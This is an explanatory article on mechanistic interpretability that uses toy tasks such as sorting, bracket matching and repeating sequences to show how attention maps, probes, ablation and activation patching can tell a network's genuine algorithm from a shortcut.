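# Distinguishing genuine algorithms from shortcuts in small neural networks trained on toy tasks

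## What counts as an algorithm and what counts as a shortcut

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. The programmer supplies the examples and the general form of the function, but nobody writes the steps from input to output. A trained network can therefore answer every test question correctly by a procedure that its designers did not have in mind. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to recover such procedures from the weights and from the intermediate values a network computes. Much of it studies very small networks on very simple problems, where researchers have some hope of determining which procedure a network uses.

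A *genuine algorithm* is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input in the task's stated range, because each step computes something the task requires. A *shortcut* is a procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution by relying on a regularity the task does not guarantee. Neither definition depends on whether the procedure resembles what a person would do.

### Toy tasks

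A toy task is an artificial task with a known correct answer for every input, such as adding numbers or matching brackets. A short program can generate the questions and answers, so the researcher knows which inputs the network trained on, which were held out, and which outputs are wrong. Nobody has a complete set of correct answers for photographs or English prose. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the usual rationale, which is that a constrained, synthetic objective reduces the confounding variables that come with real language.

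The networks are small for a similar reason. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied models with at most two layers, when the language model GPT-3 had 96. Small networks can still be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers its *AlgZoo* models, which have from 8 to 1,408 parameters, as hard cases for anyone trying to explain a network completely.

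The main cases come from seven families of toy task: continuing a repeating sequence; following chains of variables and deciding whether points in a graph are connected; digit arithmetic; modular addition (addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock) and the related task of group multiplication; checking whether brackets balance; recovering a hidden rule used to label the inputs; and finding the second-largest number in a list. Some of these are standard problems in the field. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a work on evaluating interpretability research, includes modular addition and balanced brackets among its replication tasks.

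### Inside a small transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. If the task is to output the largest of three numbers, for example, the input might be "2 5 9 =".

The input is a row of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Here each digit is one token and the equals sign is another. A learned table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of perhaps 64 numbers in a small model. Many designs also supply information about each token's position.

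That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If h is the stream entering a layer, then, ignoring a rescaling step, attention produces h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP then produces h′ + MLP(h′). The stream at any depth therefore equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the components so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so a researcher can study one component's contribution separately.

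An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at one position and the key at another gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. For instance, scores of 1, 2 and 5 become weights of about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the stream at the receiving position. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate matrices determine where a head copies from and what it copies.

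The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the equals sign into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the answer.

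These parts could find the largest number in more than one way. A head at the equals sign might give higher scores to larger digits, so that most of its attention weight falls on the largest digit wherever it appears. Another head might give its highest score to the token just before the equals sign. On "2 5 9 =", both heads copy the 9.

### One set of data, two procedures

Now suppose that every training list is in ascending order, such as 2 5 9, 1 4 7 or 0 3 8. There are 120 such lists using the digits 0 to 9 without repeats. A network that compares the numbers and keeps the largest scores 100% on them, and so does a network that outputs the last number.

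Holding back some of the 120 lists as a test set does not help, because those lists ascend too. They are in distribution, meaning drawn the same way as the training data. To tell the procedures apart, a researcher needs an input that is out of distribution, meaning drawn differently, and for which the two outputs differ. The list 9 2 5 works because its largest number is 9 and its last is 5. The list 5 2 9 is also out of order, but both procedures output 9. Over all 1,000 possible lists of three digits, "output the last number" gives the largest number for 385.

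In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three features could therefore be used to classify the pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than random guessing once location no longer went with shape.

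Designers of toy tasks can miss such shortcuts in their own data. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports three cases from its own synthetic sequence tasks. It recommends testing at positions where the intended solution and the simplest shortcut give different answers, with a separate score for each, because an overall average can hide the difference.

### Four contrasts that come apart

People who call one solution genuine and another a shortcut may mean any of four distinctions. A solution may be correct on the whole input range or only on the training distribution. It may be the procedure the designer intended or a different one. It may work on inputs of any length or only on the lengths used in training. It may compute a rule, or store examples and interpolate between them. Four ways of finding the largest of three digits show that a solution can be genuine by one of these distinctions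 and a shortcut by another.

| Procedure | Right on all 1,000 lists? | Intended? | Works on longer lists? | Computes a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the numbers, keep the largest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output the last number | No, on 385 | No | Only where the last is largest | Yes |
| Add two numbers and the distance between them, halve the total, repeat with the next number | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
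| Look up the list among 1,000 stored answers | Yes | No | No | No |

The halving procedure is exact, though it looks odd. It adds the two numbers and the difference between them, then halves the total, so for 2 and 9 it gives (2 + 9 + 7) / 2 = 9, the larger number. The shortcut "output the last number" is also always correct on ascending lists, even lists of fifty numbers, so a test on longer ascending lists would not expose it.

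Trained networks show the same mixtures. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All reached perfect measured accuracy, but they fell into two groups depending on their random starting weights. Removing the second attention layer ruined the answers of the "two-stage" networks but changed nothing in the "single-stage" ones. The single-stage networks could not sort shuffled runs of consecutive integers, even short ones. Random sampling almost never produces such a list, so a network could score 100% and still be wrong on part of the stated range.

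The weakness showed up on longer lists, which pack numbers from the same vocabulary closer together. On these lists, the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect while the single-stage ones failed. But when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the minimum of a list, the single-stage networks did better on longer lists, so the first result doesn't show that the more elaborate procedure is the genuine one.

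Failure on longer inputs is ambiguous evidence of a shortcut, because many transformers give each position its own vector, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training list are untrained. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) replaced position numbers with random ascending labels, so that long lists used labels familiar from training. Their two-layer models learned to sort lists of 5 to 25 items and made few errors on lists of 26 to 50, while models with standard position encodings did worse. But according to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), experiments have found only partial success, for example from length 50 to 150, with accuracy eventually falling. Working at any length is probably best understood as a property of the abstract procedure, which a trained transformer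 matches over some range of lengths.

On intention, the clearest case comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*. One of their rules makes each number in a sequence the sum of the previous three, with wrap-around at a fixed modulus:

q(t) = q(t−1) + q(t−2) + q(t−3)

The same rule one step earlier says that q(t−1) = q(t−2) + q(t−3) + q(t−4). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

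q(t) = 2q(t−1) − q(t−4)

which needs two earlier numbers instead of three. Networks readily learned two-number formulas of this sort. Chen and colleagues call them shortcuts, but the identity follows from the task itself, so wherever the formula applies it cannot go wrong. Its one defect is at the start: it needs four earlier numbers, and the first prediction has only three. An unexpected method need not be a bad one. Nor is there always a single method to expect. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, obtained qualitatively different algorithms for modular addition from one fixed training set by making small changes to the model's settings and starting weights.

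A model can also work in a way that falls between computing answers and storing them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four full-sized language models and found many single units that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table. For 226 − 68, one such unit responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. When enough units with overlapping patterns respond, their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

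One way to test whether a network has learned a rule is to withhold part of the task from training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) did this with chains of two operations on binary numbers. Accuracy on the chains seen in training was 88–94% whichever pair of operations was missing, but accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 28% to 73% across four case studies. The lowest score involved an operation that discards a digit, so the training examples gave less information about the missing pair. These scores suggest that learning a rule is a matter of degree.

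Some procedures do not fit either definition well. A complete table of stored answers does not rely on accidental regularities, but few people would call it an algorithm. Exact shortcuts, which are shallow procedures that are exact on the inputs they cover, are similarly hard to classify.

### Why training does not prefer the intended method

Training lowers the loss, which for these tasks is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Two procedures that give the same probabilities on every training list have the same loss. The loss on ascending lists doesn't depend on what the network does with 9 2 5. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many predictors do equally well on data like the training data, and a process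 that responds only to that performance returns an arbitrary one of them.

"Arbitrary" here means that details that leave the final score unchanged can decide the result, not that every outcome is equally likely. In the sorting experiments, 26% of networks became two-stage when both layers started with random weights of scale 0.01. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012. The choice of training examples also matters, as *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) states in its title.

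Changing the loss can also help. Chen and colleagues gave 40 times as much weight to the first prediction, which the two-number formula cannot produce. The networks then had accuracy consistent with the original three-number rule at every position, though they took longer to get the later positions right.

### Predicting what a network will do on new inputs

Two networks can agree on every input anyone has tested and still differ on untested ones, where their outputs depend on the procedure each one uses. If they agreed on every possible input, the difference between their procedures would matter only to someone interested in their internals.

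Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, measured how differently such networks can behave. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either nested properly or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts and bad nesting, such as "))((". One cluster of networks rejected nearly all of them and another accepted nearly all of them. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, but some with two or three layers did, depending on the settings and the random seed.

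A third cluster of networks accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening bracket. This rule is wrong on half of the negative training examples, so the networks cannot have been relying on it in distribution. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If they are right, a network can hold more than one procedure at once, and a correct account of how it handles its training data may still wrongly predict what it does on a new input.

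## What attention maps, probes, ablation and patching can show

Well-chosen test inputs can rule out some procedures, but many usually remain. To choose among them, researchers record the values inside the network, or change those values and see how the answer changes. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks the evidence from such methods from weakest to strongest: a correlation, the ability to decode a quantity from the activations, an effect on the answer from changing a component, an effect specific to the task, and an account of what the component computes. Attention maps and probes only record values, so they cannot provide evidence stronger than decoding. Ablation and patching can show that the answer depends on a component.

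### Attention maps

An attention map is a grid showing one head's attention pattern when the network runs on a particular input. Each row is a position that receives information, each column is a position it may come from, and darker shading means a larger weight. If the row for the equals sign in "2 5 9 =" is dark in the column for the 9, the head copies mostly from that position.

The map does not show what the head copies, what later layers do with it, or why the weight falls there. On every ascending list, a head that attends mostly to large digits gives much the same map as one that attends mostly to the token before the equals sign. In deeper layers, the residual stream at the 9's position may also hold information that earlier heads copied there from the 2 and the 5.

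In 2019, language-processing researchers disagreed about whether attention explains a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned an older design with a single attention mechanism. In that design, a recurrent network reads the text word by word and produces a state for each word, and attention then takes a weighted average of the states.

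In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They found little of either. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word) averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately. They suspected that the first network's recurrent states lowered the correlation, since the state at one word can carry information from all the others.

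They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was the same. Such alternatives were easy to find for most of their tasks. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in those records are strong evidence for the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

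Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. The search chose weights separately for each text, whereas in the real network a trained component computes them. A film review has 179 tokens on average and the output is one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

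Some of the tasks were poor test cases. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word equal weight, the score on a news classification task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the network hardly needed attention there. For tasks where attention mattered more, they trained entire networks to keep the original predictions while using different attention. The resulting attention weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's alternatives did. They also tested each set of weights in a simple model that sees one word at a time. On film reviews, the original weights gave a score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the alternative weights 0.700, so the original weights carried information about which words matter. But on one of the four datasets, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.

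Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance, which seems a fair reading of both papers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that the early studies mostly examined classifiers.

### Comparing attention with a known solution

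On a toy task, a researcher can work out which tokens a correct procedure needs and check whether the network attends to them. *Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) does this for five tasks. For each problem, a solver program writes out a step-by-step solution and marks the earlier tokens needed for each new one. In string reversal, for example, each output character depends on exactly one input character, so the marks form a diagonal line across the attention map.

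Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained language models, which were not small at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and tested them on longer problems than they had trained on. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers, first in distribution and then out of distribution. In the flip-flop task, the model tracks stored bits through a series of write, flip and read commands. In value assignment, it translates a string using a lookup table given in the input, and the longer problems also have larger lookup tables.

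| Task | Change in length | Llama-3.2 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String reversal | 1–10 to 11–50 characters | 95.8 → 53.8 | 99.0 → 21.8 | 96.9 → 6.0 |
| Addition | 1–4 to 5–10 digits | 96.9 → 1.6 | 100 → 44.8 | 100 → 2.6 |
| Multiplication | 1–3 to 4–6 digits | 86.0 → 0 | 56.3 → 0 | 89.6 → 0 |
| Flip-flop | 10 to 11–100 commands | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 88.5 | 100 → 90.1 |
| Value assignment | 5 to 10–20 symbols | 94.0 → 0.5 | 76.0 → 1.0 | 99.0 → 0 |

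The attention maps help explain some of these failures. On short strings, one head followed the correct diagonal for reversal. On longer strings, its attention stayed sharp but jumped to a distant, irrelevant token. A researcher who looked only at the short strings would have seen the pattern of a correct algorithm, with no sign that it would fail on longer ones.

Spiegel and colleagues also combined the maps of all heads and layers and measured the share of attention on the marked tokens. For Llama on string reversal, the share was 4.6% when the next token was right and 2.4% when it was wrong. For Gemma on value assignment, the shares were 5.0% and 4.9%, too close to help much in diagnosing an error. This combined measure is crude, since the share was 5% or less even for correct answers.

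To test whether attention caused the errors, they selected the heads that attended most to the marked tokens on short problems and increased those heads' attention to the marked tokens on long ones. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence than the maps alone, and it shows that the rest of the network could often use the right tokens once it received them. But the solver chose which tokens to strengthen, which is the step the network was failing to do, so the experiment does not show that the unaided network had a general algorithm for reversal.

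Attention maps are more conclusive when they show that a connection is missing. Attention is a transformer's only means of moving information between positions, so if no route through the heads leads from a necessary token to the answer, the network cannot be using that token. Spiegel and colleagues make a similar point, but add that a network can attend to irrelevant tokens and still compute correctly, as long as what it copies from them does not affect the answer.

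### Probes

A probe tests whether a researcher can recover some quantity from a network's activations. The researcher picks a quantity, such as the largest number seen so far, and a place in the network, such as the residual stream after the first layer. They run the network on many inputs and, for each one, store the vector at that place and the true value of the quantity. They then train a simple model, often linear, on some of these pairs and use it to predict the quantity for the rest.

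High accuracy on the held-out pairs means the information is present in a form the probe can extract. A common mistake is to conclude that the network uses it. Suppose the stream at the equals sign holds just two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the final layer computes the answer from *a* alone. A probe could decode *b* perfectly, even though changing *b* would never change an answer. Huang therefore ranks decoding below any effect from an intervention.

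On ascending lists, a probe for "the largest number" will succeed even if the network only copies the last number, so the test needs shuffled lists too. A powerful probe may also do the computation itself. For example, if the stream contains all three digits, a probe with hidden layers can learn to compare them. Training the same probe on a network with random weights gives a useful baseline. The section on digit arithmetic describes a case in which probes mislead.

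### Ablation

Ablation measures how much worse a network does without a component's contribution. The researcher runs the network normally, then again with the component's output overwritten, and compares its performance. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a dataset, or its output on another input, which is called resampling.

These replacements can give different results. Suppose a head adds 2 to the stream on every input, and later layers depend on that constant. Setting its output to zero may ruin the answers even though that output contains no information about the input, while replacing it with its average changes nothing. But if a head always writes either +2 or −2, its average may be 0, a value that later layers never received from it in training. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this problem as the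 argument for resampling, since zeros and averages can both take the network too far from the activations it really produces.

If ablating a component makes the answers worse, the network depended on something the component supplied. If the answers don't get worse, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose heads A and B each add 2 to the score of the correct answer, and the network gives that answer whenever the score exceeds 1. The score is 4 with both heads and 2 with either one removed, so removing just one doesn't change the answer. Removing both lowers the score to 0, and the network fails. Testing one head at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the network depends on neither, even though the whole score comes from these two heads.

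Measuring the score would help here, because each removal halves it. It would not help if B were a backup that added 2 only once A was gone, because the score would then be 2 whether both heads were present or either one was removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that tests of one component at a time can fail to distinguish such dormant backups from components that do nothing. Its method removes a main set of components first and then ranks the others by how much their ablation effect has grown. Removing A first would raise B's effect from 0 to 2.

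Real networks contain both kinds of redundancy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the language model GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found a group of heads that copy the right name, and several backups. Removing one of these backups reduced the right name's lead by 0.05 in the intact network, but by 0.31 after the main group had been removed. Removing any of three other supposed backups had about the same effect in both cases, which suggests that they were working all along, like heads A and B in the example.

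### Three ways for an ablation to go wrong

Huang used the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small to test how easily a routine ablation experiment can mislead. In the main task, which was copying, the network was given four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth.

The most basic problem was that the code could fail to remove the intended head. In GPT-2, a matrix mixes the outputs of a layer's heads into a single vector for the residual stream. Suppose two heads have outputs *a* and *b*, and the matrix turns them into (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*). Removing the first head means setting *a* to zero before the mixing, which gives (*b*, −*b*). Setting the first number to zero after the mixing gives (0, *a* − *b*), which still contains part of both heads. Huang found existing code that zeroed values after the mixing. Its results had almost no correlation with the correct ones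 (0.057), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

Accuracy was also a poor measure of the damage from ablation. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and 0% of a set of small additions. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, and near 100% an ablation can greatly lower the probability of the correct answer while leaving it the most likely one. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. The problem near 100% matters a lot for toy networks, which often reach perfect accuracy.

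Removing almost any head may do some harm, so Huang compared the most important heads with random ones. Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either type had as large an average effect as the chosen five.

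The five heads clearly mattered for copying, but they may not have been specific to it. Removing them also harmed the addition task, and the extra harm to copying was not clearly larger than when random heads were removed (p = 0.078). A larger repeat gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274). In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the heads did pass this test. Huang does not claim to know what the five heads compute, and did not check whether replacing head outputs with averages or resampled values would give the same ranking as replacing them with zeros.

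### Activation patching

Activation patching also overwrites an internal value, but the replacement comes from a second input chosen to have a different answer. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, stores a component's value from one run, inserts it into the other and lets the later layers recompute. If the answer changes to match the input that supplied the value, that value carries enough information to switch the answer in that setting.

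A patching result applies to the difference between the two inputs, so the choice of pair matters. Patching the third position from 2 5 9 into 2 5 7 could switch the answer from 7 to 9 both in a network that finds the largest number and in one that copies the last one. The pair 7 2 5 and 9 2 5 is better because a network that copies the last number answers 5 to both, which leaves no difference in the answer to transfer.

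Patching can also be done in two directions. The input with the behaviour of interest is usually called "clean", and the other "corrupted". *Noising* inserts a corrupted value into the clean run, and *denoising* inserts a clean value into the corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows that each can miss components the other finds. Heads A and B illustrate this if each adds 2 on the clean input and nothing on the corrupted one.

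| Score needed for the right answer | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (either head is enough) | Score falls from 4 to 2, answer stays right | Score rises from 0 to 2, answer becomes right |
| Above 3 (both heads are needed) | Score falls from 4 to 2, answer becomes wrong | Score rises from 0 to 2, answer stays wrong |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for the gap. Let Y be the measured output, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term:

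interaction = Y(clean) − Y(denoised) − Y(noised) + Y(corrupted)

When either head is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. This cancels the denoising effect of 1, so noising one head has no effect. When both heads are needed, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. If Y is the score itself, the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and noising and denoising give the same effect.

In GPT-2 small, one name-copying head had an effect of 2.575 by denoising, which ranked it first among the 144 heads, but only 0.294 by noising, which ranked it twelfth. In GPT-2 medium, the denoising and noising rankings had a correlation of just 0.15 on the same task. The interaction was smaller when the two inputs were very similar, and it was absent from 99 of 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from written programs. Researchers use such compiled models to check their methods because the true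 algorithm is known, but these models may be an unusually easy test for patching.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give opposite impressions of the same component. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to look up a value in a list of key–value pairs. A marker showed whether the query was the key itself or a disguised key, which the network had to translate using a fixed rule.

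In one trained network, Khemais patched the output of the first layer's MLP between the two formats. The answer flipped in 85% of cases, which suggests that this site controls how the network reads the query. But after an ablation at the same site, the network still answered 57% of the affected format's questions correctly. In nearly all its wrong answers, it had looked up the disguised key without translating it, so the ablation had damaged the translation and left the lookup intact.

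For example, suppose two components add to a score, and the network uses reading A if the total is positive and reading B if it is negative. Each component adds +1 on an A input and −½ on a B input, so the totals are +2 and −1. Patching one component from the A input into the B run gives 1 − ½ = +½, which flips the reading to A. Setting that component to zero in the B run instead gives −½, so the reading stays B.

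Patching replaces a component's value with one that favors a different answer, while ablation only removes the old value. Patching a component can therefore be enough to flip an answer even if the component isn't necessary for the original one. Part of the gap in the trained network may also be due to incomplete ablation. Khemais edited the weights to remove the main directions in which the site's output differed between the two formats, and a complete removal might have done more damage.

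### Keeping only a proposed circuit

After finding the components that seem to matter, a researcher can test them together as a circuit by ablating everything else and comparing the result with the full network. If performance stays about the same, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on those inputs, with the values used to replace the ablated activations.

A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. In the two-head example, A alone scores 2 and passes, and so does B alone. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* describes a common search method that starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection to see whether it matters. If such a search tests A first, it finds no effect and drops A, which makes B essential. Testing B first would keep A and drop B instead. A later section covers the problem of several explanations passing the same tests.

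Components outside a circuit can also affect the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit that earlier work had proposed for the name task in GPT-2 small. Ablating those heads reduced the right name's lead by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads increased the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and decreased it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated. The effect of ablating a group of heads was therefore not a reliable measure of what the group does in the working network.

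Even a complete circuit may implement a shortcut. On ascending lists, a single head that copies the last number could score perfectly on the test. To identify the procedure, a researcher also needs a claim about what each part computes. Causal scrubbing, which the section on balanced brackets explains, tests such a claim by making every internal replacement that should not matter if the claim is true.

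| Tool | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | A head takes information mainly from certain positions on these inputs | What it copies, why it chooses those positions, and whether the answer depends on them |
| Probe | The activations contain a quantity in a form the probe can extract | Whether the network uses it |
| Ablation | The network needs something the component supplies | What the component computes; if there is no effect, whether another component can replace it |
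| Activation patching | A component's value can switch the answer between two chosen inputs | Whether the component is necessary, and whether other pairs would give the same result |
| Keeping only a circuit | The circuit is enough for the behaviour on the tested inputs | Whether it is complete, and whether it computes a genuine algorithm or a shortcut |

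## Repeating sequences: copying by content or by position

Huang's ablations picked out five heads that mattered for copying, but they did not show how those heads choose the token to copy. A simpler task isolates that choice. Each training sequence is a random block of tokens repeated several times, for example

ABCDEFGHABCDEFGHABCDEFGH...

where each letter is one token. The network predicts each token from the ones before it. The first block is pure guesswork. After that, the right answer always appears somewhere earlier in the sequence, and the network only has to find it.

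### Two ways to find the next token

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as half of a two-head circuit. In the sequence A B … A, a head in an early layer attends from B to the preceding token and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at B holds both "B" and "preceded by A". At the second A, a head in a later layer attends to the position marked "preceded by A" and copies B into the prediction. The circuit needs two layers because a head scores a position using only what the residual stream holds there, and B's original embedding contains no information about A.

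The rival rule goes by distance: to predict a token, copy the one eight places before it. This rule never compares tokens.

Suppose the network has just read the A at position 9 and must predict the token at position 10. The induction circuit finds position 2, where the B follows an A. The distance rule subtracts 8 from 10 and also arrives at position 2. Both copy the B from there, so even their attention maps can look alike. If the eight tokens in the block are all different, the two rules also agree at every later position, and both are always right.

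On the training data, the induction circuit and the distance rule differ only at position 9. The network has just read the first H, so the induction circuit has no earlier H to match and nothing to copy. The distance rule copies position 1, which is correct.

Otherwise, as long as the sequence repeats its block exactly, the induction circuit and the distance rule give different predictions only when the block length changes. If the block is the seven tokens A to G, for example, the right answer after the A at position 8 is B. The induction circuit still predicts B, but the distance rule copies the A at position 1. On blocks of seven, the distance rule always repeats the token the network has just read.

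### A perfect network with no visible induction head

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Induction in a Tiny Transformer*, an individual project described on a personal website, Mooraj tried to find out which rule a trained network uses. The network has two layers, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 20 tokens. It was trained on 32-token sequences, each made of four copies of an eight-token block, and it predicted the repeated tokens perfectly.

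Mooraj looked for an induction head by measuring the attention at the expected offset, averaged across heads. The average was close to what uniform attention would give. The attention maps were diffuse, with more weight on recent tokens. Mooraj then ran three interventions and concluded that the network relies on a positional shortcut instead of the intended algorithm. The table compares the results with what each rule predicts.

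| Test | Mooraj's result | Induction circuit | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the positional embeddings | Accuracy falls to near random | Fails | Fails |
| Shift the sequence cyclically | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Put random tokens in front | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Measure attention at the source of the copied token | Near uniform, at the offset Mooraj used | High | High |

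No row favours the distance rule over an induction circuit. An induction circuit also needs positions, because its early head has to pick out the preceding token. The collapse without positional embeddings therefore shows only that the network uses positions, which both accounts require.

The cyclic shift is an even weaker test, because shifting repeated copies of ABCDEFGH by one place gives repeated copies of BCDEFGHA, which is another sequence of the kind the network trained on. Random prefixes do rule out copying from fixed positions in the opening block. A network that always filled position 17 from position 1, for example, would copy a prefix token and fail. But copying from a fixed distance back and matching by content would both still work, so the prefixes can't distinguish between them.

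The attention measurement is harder to interpret. Mooraj gives the expected offset as *i* − *P*, where *P* is the block length, which is correct if *i* is the position of the predicted token. But attention maps normally label their rows by the token being read, and if *i* is that token's position, *i* − *P* is the previous copy of the current token. An induction head attends one position later, at *i* − *P* + 1. In the example above, when the network reads position 9, the head should attend to position 2, not position 1. Both a perfect induction head and a perfect distance rule would give almost no attention to position 1.

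Averaging over heads also weakens the signal. Suppose each of the two layers has four heads, and one of the eight puts all its attention on the right token while the others spread theirs evenly over 24 tokens. The average attention on the right token is then 0.16, compared with 0.04 for uniform attention. That difference should still be visible, so averaging alone probably doesn't explain the result. But by the fourth block there are three earlier copies of the needed token, and an induction head can divide its attention among them, which lowers the average at any single offset. A preference for recent tokens is also compatible with induction. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a post by a different author, found a slight preference of this kind in a real induction head in a two-layer network.

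If attention were diffuse in every head, even at the correct offset, it would be a problem for both accounts, because the distance rule also has to take its token from one particular place. The network would instead have to recover the answer from broad averages of many tokens. Mooraj may well be right that the network copies by position, but these tests cannot establish it.

### Experiments that would decide

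The easiest check is to measure accuracy on the first token of the second block, which requires no new data. If the network is also perfect there, it must be using position for at least that token, since matching by content has no earlier occurrence to match.

Testing on blocks of seven or nine tokens would be more informative, especially if the researcher recorded the network's wrong answers as well as its accuracy. A network that follows the distance rule should repeat the current token on blocks of seven. A different error could just mean that the new length disrupted an induction circuit.

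Changing the block length doesn't rule out every positional rule, though. A reader of *1 layer induction heads and some research*, a post on a similar task, pointed out that a network could work out the block length from the sequence and then copy from that distance. This rule would handle blocks of seven without any induction head. To distinguish it from induction, a researcher could replace every earlier A with an unused token, leave the Bs in place, and have the network read a final A. The spacing is unchanged, so a rule based on distance still gives B, but an induction circuit has no earlier A to match.

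The heads can also be tested directly. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) rearrange the earlier tokens and check how the attention scores change. A head acts *positionally* on an input if the scores stay at the same positions after the rearrangement, and *symbolically* if each token's score moves with it. Applying this test to the repeating task would require moving A and B together, because otherwise the early head would store a different predecessor at B.

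Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can show both behaviours only if its attention is uniform. For each rearrangement, they measure how far the scores depart from each ideal. The variance of a head's scores over the earlier tokens can't exceed the sum of the two average squared departures. If both departures are zero, the variance is zero too, so every earlier token gets the same weight. A head with nearly uniform attention therefore passes both tests. If Mooraj's heads are as diffuse as the averages suggest, this test would not classify them, and the changed inputs would be more useful.

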